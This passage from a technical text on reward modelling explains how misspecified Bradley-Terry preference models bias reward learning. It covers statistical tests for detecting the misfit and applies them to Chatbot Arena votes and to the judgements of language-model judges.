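| At most s outliers | Penalised offsets (Bukharin and colleagues) | √((m+s)/n) | None if s/n goes to zero |
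| One unknown increasing link | OSPO or RSPO (Kallus) | Reward up to scale, 1/√n for simple classes | Unknown scale |
| Link varies by pair, majorities correct | Maximum score (Kallus) | Linear weights up to scale, n^(−1/3) | Unknown scale; for richer classes, unknown gap sizes |

### A reward outside the class

None of these methods removes the error caused by a reward class that is too small. In the example of responses with one, two and three paragraphs, the true probability of choosing two paragraphs over one is 73%, and the true probability of choosing three over two is 27%. A reward linear in length predicts the same probability for both comparisons, whatever the link function or estimator.

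An estimator can still choose a better or worse member of the class. Disagreement-based regression chooses a better one when it keeps model error from growing under a change of distribution. Kallus expects his three estimators to converge to different members if the class is wrong, because each optimises a different measure of fit. His theorems do not bound how far any of these limits is from the best policy.

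Only a larger class removes the approximation error, but it needs more data to keep sampling error down. Adding all squares and pairwise products of 4,096 features brings the total to about 8.4 million. The number of comparisons required by the bound for linear rewards then rises about 2,000-fold, even if coverage stays the same.

Coverage may also get worse. If the class in the example includes squared length as well as length, and annotators compare only one-paragraph with two-paragraph responses, many combinations of the two weights fit the data equally well but give different rewards to three-paragraph responses.

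## How far the data can reveal and measure the error

The guarantees for a misspecified Bradley-Terry model require an upper bound on its error. Most tests of fit give only a lower bound, so they can show that the model is wrong by at least some amount. Labelling a sample of pairs twice also gives an upper bound, but only for responses like those annotators have already compared.

### A test on three pairs

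Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around any triangle of responses sum to zero. To test this, we estimate the log-odds of each pair from the share p̂ of annotators who chose the first response, and compute

T = log-odds(a over b) + log-odds(b over c) − log-odds(a over c).

If k annotators compare each pair, the estimated log-odds of a pair have a variance of about 1/(k p̂(1−p̂)). The standard error of T is the square root of the sum of the three variances. We reject the model at the 5% level if T is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

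In the earlier example, annotators prefer a to b and b to c 73% of the time, and a to c 80% of the time instead of the 88% expected under Bradley-Terry. With 500 comparisons per pair, the estimated log-odds have variances of 0.010, 0.010 and 0.0125, so their sum around the cycle from a to b to c and back to a has a standard error of 0.18. The sum would be zero under the model, but it is 0.61, or 3.4 standard errors away, which is clear evidence against the model.

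The test can miss smaller violations. It has an 80% chance of rejecting the model when the true sum is about 2.8 standard errors. The table applies this to the case where the first two rates stay at 73%.

| Comparisons per pair | Smallest sum detected 80% of the time | Rate for a over c (88% under Bradley-Terry) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.09 | 71% |
| 500 | 0.51 | 82% |
| 2,000 | 0.27 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 87% |

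The test cannot detect a reward class that is too small, as in the earlier example of rewards linear in length, because the true log-odds still sum to zero.

### Many triangles at once

A set of 32 responses contains 4,960 triangles, and about 250 of them would fail the test by chance. A better test fits one score per response and adds up the squared residuals over all pairs. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, develop tests of this kind for comparisons with numerical outcomes, such as margins of victory. They simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and added a cyclic pattern involving two triangles. The classical method, which counts the triangles whose majorities form a cycle, detected the misfit 8% of the time. Counting the triangles with a significantly nonzero sum detected it 50% of the time, and pooling the residuals detected it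 82% of the time.

Singh and Davidov prove that the pooled test cannot detect a few inconsistent triples among a very large number of items, because noise from the other pairs outweighs their effect. An analyst who already suspects particular items can do better by testing those items separately.

### The smallest detectable deviation

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, work out how small a deviation any test can detect. For m responses, the deviation D is the distance from the true choice probabilities p to the nearest set of Bradley-Terry probabilities b:

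D = min over b of √( (1/m²) Σ (p_ij − b_ij)² ), summed over all ordered pairs.

If annotators compare every pair, D is essentially the root-mean-square error of the best-fitting choice probabilities. Makur and Singh call a deviation detectable if some test's worst-case probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss add up to at most ½. With k comparisons per pair, the smallest detectable D is of order 1/√(mk). Their test achieves this rate, and they prove that no test improves on it by more than a constant factor when the data include every pair.

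The rate follows from a rough calculation. The test adds up estimates of (p_ij − b_ij)² over about m² pairs. Each estimate has a random error of order 1/k, so the sum has an error of order m/k. The true sum is m²D², which is larger than this error once D² exceeds about 1/(mk). The dataset contains about m²k comparisons, so detecting a deviation of D takes about m/D² comparisons. Ignoring constants, that is 12,000 comparisons for 30 responses and a deviation of 5 percentage points. This is about 13 per pair, far too few to estimate p_ij for any single pair to within 5 points.

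### Pairs with a single label

The test of Makur and Singh needs at least two labels per pair. Let q be the predicted probability, and let y₁ and y₂ be two independent labels on the same pair, each 0 or 1. The product

(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)

then averages exactly (p − q)², and their statistic is a weighted sum of such products. With one label, the best available substitute is (y − q)², which averages (p − q)² + p(1−p). The second term is label noise of unknown size.

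No other statistic can solve this problem in general. Suppose a fair coin toss decides, separately for each pair, whether annotators prefer the first response 60% or 40% of the time. With one label per pair, the data are indistinguishable from fair coin tosses, which Bradley-Terry fits perfectly with equal rewards. No test can therefore detect that the model's choice probabilities are off by 10 percentage points on every pair.

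Counting cycles among single labels is also misleading without a baseline for how many cycles noise alone produces. If three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, choices follow Bradley-Terry, and each pair is labelled once, the three labels form a cycle 13% of the time. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) proves that for m items with equally spaced rewards, the expected number of cycles grows in proportion to m, while the number of triples grows as m³. The share of triples that form cycles through noise alone therefore falls as 1/m², so a rate that noise would explain with ten items can be strong evidence of misfit with a hundred.

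Language datasets make these tests especially hard, because most prompts have one pair of responses and most pairs have one label. Datasets with several responses per prompt do not always help, since an annotator who ranks all the responses cannot produce a cycle.

A remedy is to have a second annotator label a random sample of held-out pairs. The average of (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) over the sample estimates the mean squared error of the reward model's choice probabilities, whatever the cause. On pairs with nearly even splits, the product has a standard deviation of about 0.25. If it averages zero over 27,000 pairs, the root-mean-square error is below 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 2 points takes about a million pairs. The second annotator has to be chosen independently of the first, because one person's repeated choices agree too often, which inflates the estimate.

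### Held-out likelihood

With single labels, an analyst can still compare the reward model with a richer model on held-out comparisons. The richer model might be a network that reads both responses together and predicts the choice without assigning a reward to either. Its expected gain in average log-likelihood is

(divergence of the reward model from the truth) − (divergence of the richer model from the truth).

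The second divergence cannot be negative, so the gain g is a lower bound on the first, apart from sampling error in the held-out set. A divergence of g requires a root-mean-square error of at least √(8g) in the log-odds, so a gain of 0.02 nats per comparison implies an error of at least 0.4. If choices follow Bradley-Terry and the training set is large enough for sampling error to be negligible, the approximation error ε is at least √(2g), which is 0.2 for the same gain.

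This test can work with one label per pair because the richer model learns from similar pairs. Suppose the richer model is exactly right, and its log-odds differ from the reward model's by t on pairs with nearly even splits. The gain on a single comparison then has a mean of t²/8 and a standard deviation of about t/2. Detecting the gain with 80% probability takes about 125/t² held-out comparisons, which is 1,400 for t = 0.3 and 12,500 for t = 0.1. If the richer model shows no gain, the reward model may still be wrong, because the richer model may share its errors or have too little training data.

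Models of intermediate flexibility help identify which assumption is wrong. If replacing the logistic function with a fitted increasing curve improves the held-out likelihood, the link is probably wrong. If a larger reward model improves it, that suggests the original class was too small. If only the pairwise model improves it, there may be no reward that explains the choices, or the pairwise model may predict better because it processes both responses together.

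### Misfit in chatbot votes

The Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed allow a direct estimate of the misfit, because many people voted on each pair. The data cover 32 language models and 74 pairs, each pair with at least 100 decisive votes. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model's 31 free scores to 74 pairs leaves 43 independent loops around which the log-odds might not sum to zero.

The likelihood-ratio statistic comparing the Bradley-Terry fit with a separate probability for each pair is 70.6. Noise alone would produce about 43, or roughly 60% of this. The rest is about 0.0013 bits per comparison, with a standard error of about half that, and corresponds to an error of about 2 percentage points in the choice probabilities. The largest triangle sums are about 3 standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable among so many triangles, so the evidence of misspecification comes from the total misfit.

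The misfit is too small to justify a richer model at this sample size. Giving each pair its own probability adds 43 parameters, and estimating them raises the expected log loss by about 43/(2 × 15,001) = 0.0014 nats per held-out comparison. Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption would lower the loss by only about 0.0009 nats, so Bradley-Terry should predict new votes slightly better, even though the test rejects it at the 1% level. The richer model would predict better only after about 23,000 votes.

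Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend their test to any known link function and apply it to votes from the same site. They took the 5 to 21 most frequently compared models and repeatedly split the votes in half, using one half for fitting and the other for testing. They set the threshold so that the test would reject a correct statistical model 5% of the time. It rejected in about 10% of the splits with few models and about 60% with 21. The normal link also fitted worse as they added models, so switching to it does not remove the misfit.

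A test on more models can detect smaller deviations, so the increase from 10% to 60% does not show that the misfit itself grows. The test also keeps track of which response appeared first, so any tendency to favour the first response counts as misfit. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* describes a Bradley-Terry model with a separate term for position, which could account for this tendency.

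Both analyses score whole language models and pool votes over prompts and voters. As Xing notes, pooling can itself create cyclic patterns. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a reward model fits individual responses to a given prompt.

### Cycles in the choices of language models

When a language model makes the choices, researchers can repeat each comparison many times, which makes inconsistencies easier to detect. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If i beats j and j beats k, each more than half the time, then i must beat k at a rate at least as high as both of those. This condition holds for every increasing link function, so a violation cannot come from the logistic curve having the wrong shape.

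All the models violated the condition on all the datasets by more than sampling noise would explain (p < 0.01), even with controls for the prompt, the order of the options and their labels. The paper finds that several latent orderings predict the choices better than a single one. This is stronger evidence against a single reward than the Arena votes, but it is about the preferences of language models, not people.

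How researchers elicit a judgement also affects how often cycles appear. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured the share of cyclic triples among language models' judgements on Nectar, RM-Bench and MT-Bench. Methods that score each response separately produced negligible cycles compared with methods that rank pairs directly. Ordering responses by their mean scores cannot produce a cycle, so consistent labels from such a judge don't show that human preferences are consistent. The paper also notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists, which makes it hard to check whether a judge's cycles match those of people.

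### Responses that annotators have not compared

Makur and Singh point out that any choice probability for an unobserved pair is consistent with the data. But the bound on policy value also requires a small reward error on the responses that the learned and best policies choose. In the earlier five-response example, the fitted reward predicted every recorded choice probability exactly, yet the greedy policy lost 0.4.

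Even if the data contain the relevant responses, an average over all pairs can hide a large error on those responses. Suppose the policy's responses resemble 1% of the recorded pairs, and the predicted probabilities are off by 20 percentage points on those pairs and exact on the rest. The root-mean-square error over the whole dataset is then 2 points, about the same as in the Arena votes. This error could not be reliably detected with a million randomly chosen pairs with two labels each, but it could be with about 300 pairs from the relevant 1%.

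An analyst can also sample new responses from the trained policy and collect comparisons on them. These comparisons show how far the reward model overrates the policy's responses, but the analyst has to collect new ones whenever further training changes the policy. The bound also depends on how far the reward model underrates the best policy's responses, which the analyst cannot sample without already knowing the best policy.
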